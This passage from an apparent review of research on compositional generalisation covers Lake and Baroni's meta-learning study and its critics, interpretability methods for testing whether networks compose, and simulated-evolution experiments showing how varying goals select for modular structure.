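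2. "Pok" puts what follows it before what precedes it, so the answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN RED.

A network could also take a shortcut by using the last study example as a template and replacing "tol" with "mib" and "mib" with "gar". It would get the right answer without having learned what "pok" does in general.

During training, the network also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the transformer without this task, and its accuracy on new queries fell from 95% to 69%.

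### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 learned a language of four colour words and three function words from 14 study examples, which stayed on the screen, and answered 10 queries. The transformer did the same task. Its training had not included this language or any version of it with different words and colours.

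| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with the reversing word that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. This network was the most systematic of ten training runs, and it got every query right when it always gave its most probable answer.

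Lake and Baroni deliberately trained the network to make errors. In 20% of the training queries, they replaced the correct answer with a heuristic one, either by translating each word into one colour or by sometimes swapping the arguments of a function. They chose 20% to match people's accuracy, so the similar overall scores are weak evidence that the network learns as people do. The network also predicted, to some extent, which queries people would find hard (a correlation of 0.79 across the ten queries), which is more informative.

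A symbolic model that was given the correct grammar and made the same types of error predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network did better only in a second task, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of unknown phrases without any examples. After training on some participants' guesses, the network predicted the guesses of the rest better than a symbolic model with three fixed human biases did.

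Two control experiments show that the network succeeded because it had practised composition. A transformer of the same design that trained only on the 14 study examples scored 0% on the queries in all ten runs. Another, trained on the same stream of episodes but only to copy answers from the study examples, predicted people's answers poorly.

### Results on SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni turned the SCAN benchmark into episodes by shuffling the meanings of its verbs and directions. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and TURN LEFT in the next, while words such as "twice" kept their meanings. They did something similar with the nouns and verbs in COGS. They restored the original meanings for the tests. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

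| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 93.92% | 99.13% |

Without the shuffling, the JUMP action would occur only in the answer to the bare command "jump". The shuffling helps by also placing it inside long answers, so the network practises producing it there.

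The method did not help with longer sequences or new sentence structures. It scored 0% on SCAN's length split and on the three types of COGS sentence with unfamiliar structures.

### What Lake and Baroni claimed

Lake and Baroni claim that "neural networks can achieve human-like systematicity when optimized for their compositional skills", and that their evidence answers the 1988 challenge. They emphasise that their transformer is standard, with no added symbolic machinery, so its systematicity comes from training rather than its architecture.

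They say the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but they don't expect it to work on forms of generalisation that the network has not practised. They had not tested it on the full complexity of natural language. The method is meant to show only what adults can do with these skills, not how people acquire them.

### Repeated rules and inconsistent answers

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 validation episodes that Lake and Baroni had kept out of training to check the network's progress. All of them had new grammars, but 179 repeated a combination of three functions from training and differed only in which words named the functions. Willkomm and colleagues later recounted the episodes and found 178 repeats, 21 new combinations of familiar functions and only one episode with a new function.

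A network cannot solve the repeated episodes by memorisation, because it still has to work out from the examples which word has which function. But a high validation score mostly shows that it can attach new labels to familiar sets of rules. This limitation applies less to the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded the language used in that comparison from training, along with any relabelled version of it.

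Woydt and colleagues also had the released network answer every validation query ten times. On the three worst episodes, 41%, 52% and 54% of its answers were correct. In the worst episode, the network often confused a word that meant "twice" with one that meant "thrice". The only study example of "twice" had a colour word followed by both words, which gave that colour six times. Since other examples showed that "thrice" triples the colour, a careful learner could infer that "twice" doubles it.

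The network also parsed nested commands inconsistently. "A before B twice" can mean A before (B twice) or (A before B) twice, and a study example with "thrice" supported the first reading. Some of the network's answers matched neither reading and made sense only as (A before B) thrice.

These three scores are the lowest of 200 and come from random sampling of a network that had trained on deliberate errors. Willkomm and colleagues repeated the sampling and found that this network averaged 84% over all the episodes, or 96% when it gave its most probable answers. A version trained without the deliberate errors averaged 93% when sampled. So 41% is not typical of the network's performance. However, the deliberate errors do not explain the low score on the worst episode, because all five networks they tested, including the version trained without those errors, scored between 37% and 42% on it.

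### Failures with familiar rules

More serious problems appeared when researchers changed the queries but kept the rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version without deliberate errors on the language that people had learned. They generated 100 new queries and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. On the other 24, its success depended on the assignment.

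One query had the form "A surround B after B thrice", where "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another and "after" reverses two phrases. The network gave the intended answer in 46% of cases, or a defensible one in 70%. It reliably answered "B surround B after B thrice", which differs by one word. Accuracy on the harder query depended on which colour had appeared only on its own in the examples, ranging from 16% when that colour was yellow to 62% when it was green. Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the share of defensible answers to 86%, but the effect of colour remained.

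Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained the network without any functions whose output had four parts. It then could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised shorter and longer repetitions.

Willkomm and colleagues found the clearest failure. They used two function words: f reverses the phrases on either side of it, and g leaves them in order. The grammar applied f before g. If a, b, c and d are colour words for A, B, C and D, then:

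- "a f b g c" gives B C A.
- "b c a f d" gives D B C A.
- "a f b g c f d" also gives D B C A, because it combines the two steps above.

The transformer answered both of the shorter queries correctly in 98.8% of cases like this, but never answered the full query correctly. About 80% of the time it gave the answer for a query with f in all three places, which here would be D C B A. It answered queries that did have f in all three places perfectly, so length was not the problem. The network that Lake and Baroni had trained without deliberate errors showed the same pattern.

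This result is much stronger evidence against the claim than the worst validation episodes, because the functions, query length and examples were all within the range covered in training. But long chains of functions were rare in training, where 76.5% of queries used at most one function. The failure therefore suggests that the network relies on familiar templates, like the shortcut in "mib pok gar sen", and has no general procedure for applying one function after another.

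Giving a network more study examples per episode than it had in training could make it less accurate. Willkomm and colleagues trained a transformer with 14 study examples per episode, and it answered about 90% of new queries correctly. When they gave it 40 examples, accuracy fell to 2%.

### Whether people make similar mistakes

People got almost a fifth of the original queries wrong, so a network can make mistakes and still be as systematic as people. The type of mistake matters more. Woydt and colleagues distinguish between errors that come from consistently applying a wrong assumption and erratic errors that follow no rule. By this standard, reading "twice" as "thrice" every time would be a fairly mild error, and switching between incompatible readings of the same command would be worse.

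Nobody knows how people would do on most of the critics' tests. The 25 participants learned one language and answered ten queries. Woydt and colleagues expect a person to suspect that two different words mean different things, and Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to learn "repeat four times" from neighbouring cases. Both predictions are plausible, but neither team tested its own. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that human performance on their chains of functions is also unknown.

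The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that the network behaved much like people on one language and a small set of queries. The critics have shown that the network is not systematic across the range of its own training, though they have not shown that people are systematic either. It would be surprising, however, if people understood both steps of the f and g query but almost never managed to combine them.

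*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained by meta-learning could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it learned better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Whether the designers put the ability in by hand

Lake and Baroni wrote the program that generated the training episodes, though they wrote no rules into the network itself. Every episode had reusable words and consistent rules for combining them, and training rewarded the network for using them on every query. One could object that this moves the compositional structure from the network's design to its training data without explaining where that structure comes from.

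Irie and Lake (2024) defend meta-learning in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, arguing that networks did badly on tests of composition because ordinary training never required them to compose. Meta-learning provides an incentive to improve at composition and a chance to practise it. The network also learns its own method, just as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without hand-written definitions of either.

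Meta-learning is a good way to build a network that composes, but it can explain human systematicity only if ordinary life provides similar practice. It might, since children often hear a new word and soon have to use it in new phrases. Pre-school children also seem to combine visual functions in ways that infants do not, which could be due to learning or to maturation. Irie and Lake say they know of no successful model that has learned from episodes resembling a child's environment in content and quantity. They also concede that people usually have to design the episodes, and that meta-trained networks still have difficulty with tasks unlike those in training.

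They suggest that large language models, unlike other networks, do not need designed episodes. Ordinary text often introduces a new concept and then uses it in other combinations a few sentences later, so learning to predict the next word may include some practice in composition. This could help explain why language models can use words that a prompt has just defined.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to images and ensured that the tests used new combinations. In each episode, hidden rules determine how coloured objects on a grid change. For instance, L-shaped objects might move down, green objects might flip, and objects with a certain neighbour might grow. The study examples show single changes and pairs of changes, and the query requires all three at once. The three types of change in a test episode never all appeared together in a training episode.

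A small transformer answered an average of 87% of queries correctly across four ways of splitting the data. This is better evidence of generalisation to new combinations than the original validation score. But when Mondorf and colleagues left pairs of changes out of the study examples, accuracy fell to 21%. The network could usually combine three changes after seeing examples with two, but rarely after seeing only single changes.

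More varied training might fix such failures, or it might only teach the network more templates. Willkomm and colleagues propose training on a wider range of episodes and repeating their tests to find out which. If a network trained on chains of three functions still failed on chains of four made from the same functions, the training would have raised the maximum chain length it could handle without giving it a general way to compose.

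## Whether the representations inside networks are compositional

What a test score implies about a network's representations depends on the test. Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- The network succeeds on a test that does not demand systematicity. We can conclude nothing about its representations, because memorisation or a shortcut may have been enough.
- The network succeeds on a test that does demand systematicity. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, it must then have systematic representations, though that view is disputed. A network that succeeded without them would overcome the challenge of 1988.
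- The network fails a test that demands systematicity. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and fail to use them.

A failure to generalise can be hard to interpret. In the COGS benchmark, networks turn sentences into logical formulas, and they did badly on unfamiliar sentence structures. A revised version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the variable numbering without changing what the formulas mean. Vegner and colleagues report that the same models then did much better on unfamiliar structures, so at least part of the original failure came from the notation rather than an inability to compose.

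### Why decoding a feature does not prove that a network uses it

A common way to look for a feature inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's internal vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and predicts that the feature is present if the sum is above a threshold.

A successful probe shows that a network's representation contains the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network represents each object with two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and the next layer gives the colour number a weight of zero. A probe could identify the colour perfectly, even though changing that number would not change the network's output. This also happens in practice. Vegner and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered properties that were irrelevant to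 the task, or that the experimenters had distributed at random in the data.

They also describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a transformer had to make predictions from new combinations of hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from the transformer's activations (the values its units compute for a given input), but the transformer did not use this information and failed on combinations unlike those in training. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as its input.

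To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change or remove the feature and observe the effect on the output. Studies without this step can still find interesting patterns, but these are harder to interpret.

### Adjectives and nouns in language models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what language models encode with how they answer. They used three tasks:

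- AddOne asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that the thief was arrested.
- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb asks which of two expressions is closer in meaning to a noun. For "coat", the right answer is "trenchcoat" and not "turncoat".

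Dhar and colleagues tested 12 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from four families. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions often did worse than the basic versions. On AddOne, for example, the basic Qwen2.5-Coder scored 78 out of 100, the instruction-trained version 21 and the larger version 13. But probes did better than chance in every family, and their results changed little with size or instruction training. The researchers conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not consistently turn it into correct answers.

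A simpler explanation for much of this is that some of the models were probably giving the same answer to every question, and some of the large drops may come from a switch to the other answer. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is the weighted F1 score a model would get by always giving the same answer if each of the two answers were correct half the time. Three models from different families also had identical scores of 78.49 on AddOne.

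The probes also had an advantage, since Dhar and colleagues trained them on labelled examples of AddOne and PLANE, whereas the language models received only a prompt. A probe may therefore have learned part of the task from those examples. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the encoded information affects the models' answers.

### Computing the vector of a whole from the vectors of its parts

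If a network's representations are compositional, it should be possible to compute the vector for "jump twice" from the vectors for its parts. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure how far a network departs from this ideal. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations, so that combining two things and then mapping the result gives the same outcome as mapping each thing and then combining. Their homomorphism error at a given layer is the average, over many pairs of expressions, of

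d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))

Here e₁ ∘ e₂ is the expression made by joining e₁ and e₂, and Φ gives the network's vector for an expression. The operation ⋆ combines two vectors, and the researchers train it to predict the vector of the whole expression. The distance d is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual vectors. For example, if the prediction is (1.0, 0.4) and the actual vector is (1.0, 0.5), then d = (0² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.005.

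An and Du trained small transformers on a language like SCAN, with commands such as "jump twice" and "look then walk". They inserted meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands, then tested the networks on clean commands. As the number of meaningless words rose from 0 to 15, the homomorphism error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. In a curve fitted to the averages for each noise level, homomorphism error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73).

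This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and the noise could have affected both quantities separately. Any measure that rises steadily with noise would show a similar correlation. The test commands contained 5 to 12 verbs, whereas the training commands in this experiment had two, so the accuracy figures mainly reflect performance on longer commands rather than on held-out combinations of the same length.

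A deeper problem is that An and Du define the vector of the whole as the average of the vectors of its parts. For connectors such as "then", the operation ⋆ receives the vectors of both parts, so it can predict the whole perfectly by averaging them, whatever the network has learned. This may be why the error for connectors barely changed as the noise increased. A stricter test would take the vector of the whole from somewhere else, such as the network's state after processing the phrase, and evaluate ⋆ on pairs it had not been trained on.

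In a further experiment, An and Du added the error for modifiers to the quantity that training minimises. This reduced the error and improved accuracy on the test commands (p = 0.023, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the change had no effect). But the added objective has the same flaw, since ⋆ again receives the vectors of both parts and only has to average them. A network can also reduce the error by making all its vectors smaller, so the improvement may not come from more compositional representations.

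### Subnetworks for separate subroutines

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for compositional structure in a network's weights. They call a network structurally compositional if it divides a task into subroutines, carries out each in a separate part of the network and combines the results. A network could instead learn a template for the whole task.

In one of their tasks, a network receives four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth. It could do this with one detector for "inside" and another for "contact", or with a single template for images that have both properties. To find out which, Lepori and colleagues proceeded as follows:

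1. They trained the network until it was more than 99% accurate, then froze its weights.
2. They searched for a small subnetwork that could judge "inside" regardless of contact. The search, a form of pruning, switches individual weights off but does not otherwise change them.
3. They tested this subnetwork on problems in which the odd image differed only in "inside", and on others in which it differed only in "contact".
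4. They removed the subnetwork from the full network and gave the remainder the same two tests.

If the network has separate detectors, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" problems and the remainder should do better on the "contact" problems. If it has a single template, the subnetwork and the remainder should each do equally well on both kinds of problem. Removing the subnetwork also guards against the possibility that the search might assemble an "inside" detector from weights that the full network uses for something else.

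Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure with other pairs of visual properties and with rules of English grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. Many networks had separate subnetworks for the subroutines, but most did not divide the task perfectly. Language models had this structure more consistently if they had been pretrained.

These results are direct evidence of modular structure but less direct evidence of compositional structure, which also requires that the network can reuse its parts. For example, a network could have an "inside" detector that works only together with its "contact" detector, and so would be useless in a rule about "inside" and the number of shapes.

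Mondorf and colleagues found that their PCFG SET circuit for "repeat" also performed "copy" with 90% accuracy, while their circuit for "copy" scored 0% on "repeat". This is consistent with a network that repeats a string by copying it and then using some further mechanism to copy it again. However, the "repeat" circuit could instead contain its own copying mechanism, so this result does not prove that the network uses the same parts for both functions.

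### A better solution inside a worse network

Pruning can also reveal an ability that the full network does not show. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a transformer to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

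| | Ordinary test sentences | Phrase describes an indirect object |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 99.9% | 47.0% |
| Subnetwork | 99.8% | 91.4% |

The full network therefore contained most of what it needed for the new structure, but other weights interfered. This is a clear example of the possibility Vegner and colleagues raise, that a network may fail a test that part of it could pass.

One reason for caution is that Kumon and Yanaka used sentences with the new structure to choose which weights to keep. They tested the subnetwork on different sentences, but it could still have learned something about the structure from the search. Results for another structure suggest that the search cannot produce a good solution from just any network. When the phrase described the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the same kind of search raised accuracy from 0% to 57% in translation,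 but only from 0.1% to 12.4% when the output was a logical formula.

Kumon and Yanaka then used concept erasure to test whether the subnetwork relied on grammar. This method alters a network's internal vectors so that no linear probe can detect a chosen feature, while changing other information as little as possible. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetwork's accuracy on the new structure to almost zero. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the subnetwork depends on the information.

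They next removed only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects. A fully compositional solution would have failed completely, but accuracy fell only partway, so the subnetwork must have had another way to get some answers right. It learned this other method within the first 200 of 500 passes through the training data, and its use of grammar kept improving after that.

Kumon and Yanaka call the other method non-compositional because it does not use the grammatical features they removed, but it might still use parts and rules of a kind they did not look for. Even so, the full network contained a better solution than its answers indicated, and some of the subnetwork's correct answers did not depend on the expected structure.

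The training data also affected which solution the network used. Kumon and Yanaka added sentences in which a relative clause, such as "who left", described an indirect object. These sentences did not contain the tested structure, but they showed that indirect objects can have descriptions. The full network's accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points, and it relied more on the relevant grammar.

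### Correct answers without an intermediate step

Language models can also reach correct answers with no sign of the expected composition. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models 18 two-step tasks. In one, the model gives the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, it gives the birth year of a film's director, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. The prompt contained ten examples with only the input and the final answer.

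Models often failed on examples for which they could do both steps separately. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on 20% to 100% of these examples, depending on the task. Across four of the tasks, this failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o, which answers directly, and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the intermediate step. This method applies a model's final output layer to a vector from the middle of the model to get a ranking of words. If "authentic" ranks highly in a middle layer and "auténtico" ranks highly in a later one, the model seems to find the opposite before translating it. They scored each word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top word, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third.

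The opposite of a word appeared clearly before its Spanish translation, but a film's director did not appear before the director's birth year. In most examples, an intermediate word either clearly appeared or clearly did not. The highest score of any intermediate word was at least 0.5 or below 0.1 in 82% of all examples.

The presence of an intermediate step was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). Models answered some examples correctly with no detectable intermediate step and answered others incorrectly even though the step was present. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model composed it, and detecting the right intermediate step does not reliably predict a correct answer.

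The way the model represents words is a much better predictor of which method it uses. In some tasks, adding the same vector to the model's input vector for any input gives roughly the output vector for the answer. The more closely a task fits this pattern, the less evidence there is of an intermediate step (r² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model may treat such a relation as a single basic function, much as Hupkes and colleagues suspected that their networks learned some pairs of functions as units.

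The logit lens can miss an intermediate step if the model represents it in a form unlike its output. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar pattern with another decoding method. They also intervened on the model by taking a vector from it while it was finding the German for the opposite of one word, and inserting that vector while it was finding the Spanish for the opposite of another. If the vector carried the first word's opposite, the model's output should shift towards the Spanish translation of that opposite.

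It did, but only partly. The original answer's score fell by 0.95, while the score for the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite rose by 0.20. The German answer's score rose by 0.24, so the vector also carried either that answer or the instruction to translate into German. The intermediate word affects the output in this task, but the vector does not hold it as a separate piece that researchers can transfer on its own.

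Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test which method works better on new combinations. A model can go straight from a film to a year if it has learned that association. A model that first identifies the director could, in principle, then use any other fact it has learned about that director, including one it had never connected with the film.

### A circuit that combines familiar parts

Researchers can sometimes follow the whole computation in a small network. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained a transformer on 10,000 episodes similar to Lake and Baroni's. To answer each question, the transformer must apply a function shown in the examples to new symbols. It answered 98% of 2,000 held-out episodes correctly.

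An invented episode shows how it works. Suppose A means RED, B means BLUE, C means GREEN and D means PINK, and the example "C S D" gives PINK GREEN. The question is "B S A". The transformer uses attention to do the following:

1. It marks each symbol's position in the question. B is first and A is third.
2. It passes these positions to the colours, so BLUE gets "first" and RED gets "third".
3. In the example of the function, it links each output colour to a position on the left. PINK comes from D, which is third, and GREEN comes from C, which is first.
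4. To produce its first colour, it reads "third" from PINK, finds the colour marked "third" in the question and outputs RED.
5. To produce its second colour, it reads "first" from GREEN and outputs BLUE.

The positions are much like the roles in Smolensky's tensor products, and the colours are the fillers. The same procedure works for any colours because it matches positions, without needing a stored answer for each combination.

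Tang and colleagues tested this account by swapping the position information for A and B inside the network while leaving everything else unchanged. The part of the network that selects the next colour then shifted its attention from RED to BLUE, as the account predicts. Damage to the network alone would not explain a shift to that particular colour.

This is the most direct evidence here that a standard transformer can learn to compute with roles and fillers without symbolic machinery added by its designers. Several parts of the network do similar jobs, and Tang and colleagues could not change its complete answers by altering only one of them. They studied only a four-layer transformer and leave open whether larger models contain similar circuits.

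The held-out episodes used new combinations of colours and functions, but individual functions could have appeared in training. Each question also applied only one function, so the circuit never had to pass the result of one function to another. Lake and Baroni's network failed at that step when Willkomm and colleagues joined two familiar operations into one query.

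## How changing environments can select for modular structure

Meta-learning trains a network to compose by giving it a new grammar in every episode. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that a changing task can also affect a system's internal organisation. They used simulated evolution, in which a program randomly alters a population of designs and those with the best scores leave the most copies. The surviving designs were modular when the task kept changing in a regular way, but tangled when it stayed the same.

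The experiment addressed a puzzle in biology. Living things have separate organs, and many proteins have distinct parts with their own functions, but simulated evolution rarely produces such modular structure. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, give two reasons. Non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones, and they usually perform slightly better or require fewer resources to build. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because so many connections between modules are possible that at least one almost always improves performance.

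### Logic circuits with alternating goals

Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Enough of these gates can compute any logical function. One goal was

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With this goal fixed, evolution typically produced a compact circuit with no separate parts. One example had ten gates.

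In the other condition, the goal switched every 20 generations between this formula and the same formula with OR in place of AND. The evolved circuits had one module for x XOR y, another for w XOR z, and a third that combined the two results. One of these circuits had 11 gates, one more than the tangled circuit. When the goal switched, mutations rewired the third module and left the XOR modules unchanged. Goals like these are called modularly varying goals because they combine the same subgoals in different ways.

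To measure modularity, Kashtan and Alon used a score from network science called Q. For a given division of a network into modules, Q is the sum over all modules of

share of connections inside the module − (share of connection ends in the module)²

The squared term is roughly the share of connections that would fall inside the module by chance. For example, two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, three of them inside each triangle. Each triangle has half of the connection ends, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. A program searches for the division with the highest Q, then rescales that value so that random networks score about 0 and the most modular ones score 1.

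Circuits evolved under alternating goals also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations than circuits evolved under a fixed goal. The speed-up was larger for harder goals, growing roughly as the 0.7th power of the time the goal took when fixed. If one goal took ten times as long as another, its speed-up was about five times as large. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reports a possible explanation from Kashtan and colleagues, which is that a change of goal can free a population stuck with a design that every small change makes worse.

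When the goals shared no subgoals, the populations usually found no good solution to any of them and did not become modular.

### A model with four numbers

Circuits are too complicated for an exact analysis, so Kashtan and colleagues built a much simpler model. The evolving system is a 2 × 2 matrix A that turns an input v, a pair of numbers, into an output Av. A goal specifies the right output for a given input. The fitness of the matrix is

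− (squared distance between Av and the right output) − ε × (sum of the squared entries of A)

The second term is the cost of building the system, and ε is small because correct outputs matter more than savings. Suppose the first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Three matrices are of interest:

| Matrix | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Cost |
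|---|---|---|---|
| [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ε |
| [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | ε |
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the identity matrix | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2ε |

The first matrix is the best solution for the first goal alone. Each output is the average of both inputs, so the matrix is tangled. Its penalty is low because squaring penalises one large entry more than two small ones, but it fails completely on the second goal. The identity matrix is modular, since each output depends on only one input. It achieves both goals, with twice the penalty.

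To see why alternation leads to the identity matrix, call the entries of the first row a and b. The first goal requires a + b = 1, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. The second goal requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both. The same reasoning gives 0 and 1 for the second row. The two goals together therefore determine the matrix, though neither does alone. They do not have to be present at the same time, because the matrix still carries the effects of the previous goal when the goal changes.

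The sum a + b and the difference a − b also explain the speed. Kashtan and colleagues assume that each entry changes in proportion to its effect on fitness. Under the first goal, an error in a + b makes the output wrong, so selection corrects it at a rate of 4 + 2ε. The difference a − b doesn't affect the output for (1, 1), so only the building cost acts on it, at a rate of 2ε. With ε = 0.01, these rates are 4.02 and 0.02. Under the second goal the rates swap, so if the goals alternate quickly, both quantities approach their final values at an average rate of 2.02, about a hundred times faster than the slow stage under a fixed goal.

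This speed-up differs slightly from the one in the circuit experiments, where the researchers counted the generations until a circuit gave only correct answers. In the matrix model, a system with a fixed goal gives almost correct answers as soon as a + b is close to 1, and the long period of evolution that follows only reduces the penalty on its matrix elements. Kashtan and colleagues compare this stage to the plateaus in more complex problems, where most mutations do not change the score and a population drifts for a long time. They may be right, but the model does not demonstrate the similarity, because it has no better solution to reach after a plateau.

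The model also shows that changing goals favour whatever solution the goals share, whether or not it is modular. Suppose instead that (1, 1) should become (2, 0) and (1, −1) should become (0, 2). The only matrix that does both is [[1, 1], [1, −1]], in which every output depends on every input, so alternating between these goals would quickly lead to a non-modular system. Kashtan and colleagues also found such cases in larger versions of the model, but they are rare there. Two randomly chosen goals usually have no solution in common, and the system settles near a compromise that satisfies neither.

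If the goal stops changing, the matrix slowly returns to a non-modular form, which is fitter for a single goal. Kashtan and colleagues therefore predict that organisms in constant environments will gradually lose their modularity. They cite a study in which bacteria from fairly constant environments, such as parasites that live inside cells, seemed to have less modular metabolic networks than bacteria from varied environments such as soil. This fits the prediction, but parasites also differ from soil bacteria in other ways, such as having fewer genes.

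### Adaptation to new goals

A system that has evolved under two alternating goals might be good only at those two. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether circuits could also cope with goals they had never met. Their goals had the form

f(g(x, y), h(w, z))

where f, g and h are each logical functions of two inputs. In one series, for example, f was OR, while g and h were either XOR or EQ, which gives 1 if its inputs are equal. The population contained 5,000 circuits of up to 12 gates and evolved for 100,000 generations, with a new goal every 20 generations.

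After a few thousand generations, the circuits could adapt to each familiar goal with only one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Circuits that had evolved for one fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations. Needing more mutations slows adaptation because several useful ones rarely occur together. Each circuit had a genome of 104 bits and averaged 0.7 mutations per generation. At that rate, a particular one-bit change should appear in about 34 of the 5,000 circuits in every generation, but a particular pair of changes should appear in only one circuit about every four generations.

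This comparison was unequal, because only one of the populations had met the new goals before. Parter and colleagues therefore also used two kinds of goal that were new to both. Some combined familiar subgoals in a new way, much like the held-out combinations in tests of neural networks. Others contained one unfamiliar subgoal, such as AND in place of XOR. The researchers put equal numbers of circuits from each background into one population and recorded whose descendants took over:

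- With new combinations of familiar subgoals, the circuits from varying goals won about 75% of the runs.
- With one unfamiliar subgoal, they won about 70%.
- With randomly chosen logical functions, each side was equally likely to win.

The 75% figure is clearly above the 50% expected by chance, but far from a guarantee. The circuits' gain was specific to goals with the same division into parts. The result for random functions shows that they had not become better at adapting in general.

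Parter and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated RNA molecules, selected for folding into a target shape. The modules were sections of the molecule that could form a hairpin or an open loop. Molecules that evolved under varying goals did better in about 68% of the runs when the new target recombined section shapes from earlier goals, but had no significant advantage when one section had to take a new shape. The researchers suggest the effect was weaker than in circuits because any molecule with the right shape already has separate sections, whereas a circuit can compute a modular function without being modular itself.

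### Why this is not zero-shot performance

The circuits in these experiments adapted after the goal had changed. Tests such as SCAN, run with the network's weights frozen, instead measure zero-shot performance, which is performance in the new condition before any further learning or evolution.

In fact, modular structure could not have improved zero-shot performance here. A circuit receives the values of x, y, w and z but no information about the current goal. Two circuits that compute the old goal perfectly therefore give identical outputs, even if one is modular and the other is tangled, and they get the same score when the goal changes. If the goal switches from

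(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

to the version with OR, both circuits are right on exactly 8 of the 16 possible inputs. The modular circuit is better only in that a small change will fix it.

Parter and colleagues found that, in circuits evolved under varying goals, certain positions in the genome act as triggers, where a single mutation switches a module from one familiar function to another. The effects of mutations in general were also more confined to the module where they occurred. A typical mutation changed 14% of the gate outputs in its own module and 1% of those in other modules, compared with 12% and 4% in circuits evolved under a fixed goal.

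Circuits evolved under varying goals were more adaptable but less robust to random mutations. They were close to designs that did something else, so a mutation was more likely to change their function than that of circuits evolved under a fixed goal. They also tended to use more gates than necessary. When Parter and colleagues made the goal permanent and slightly penalised large circuits, the ability to adapt declined within a few tens of generations.

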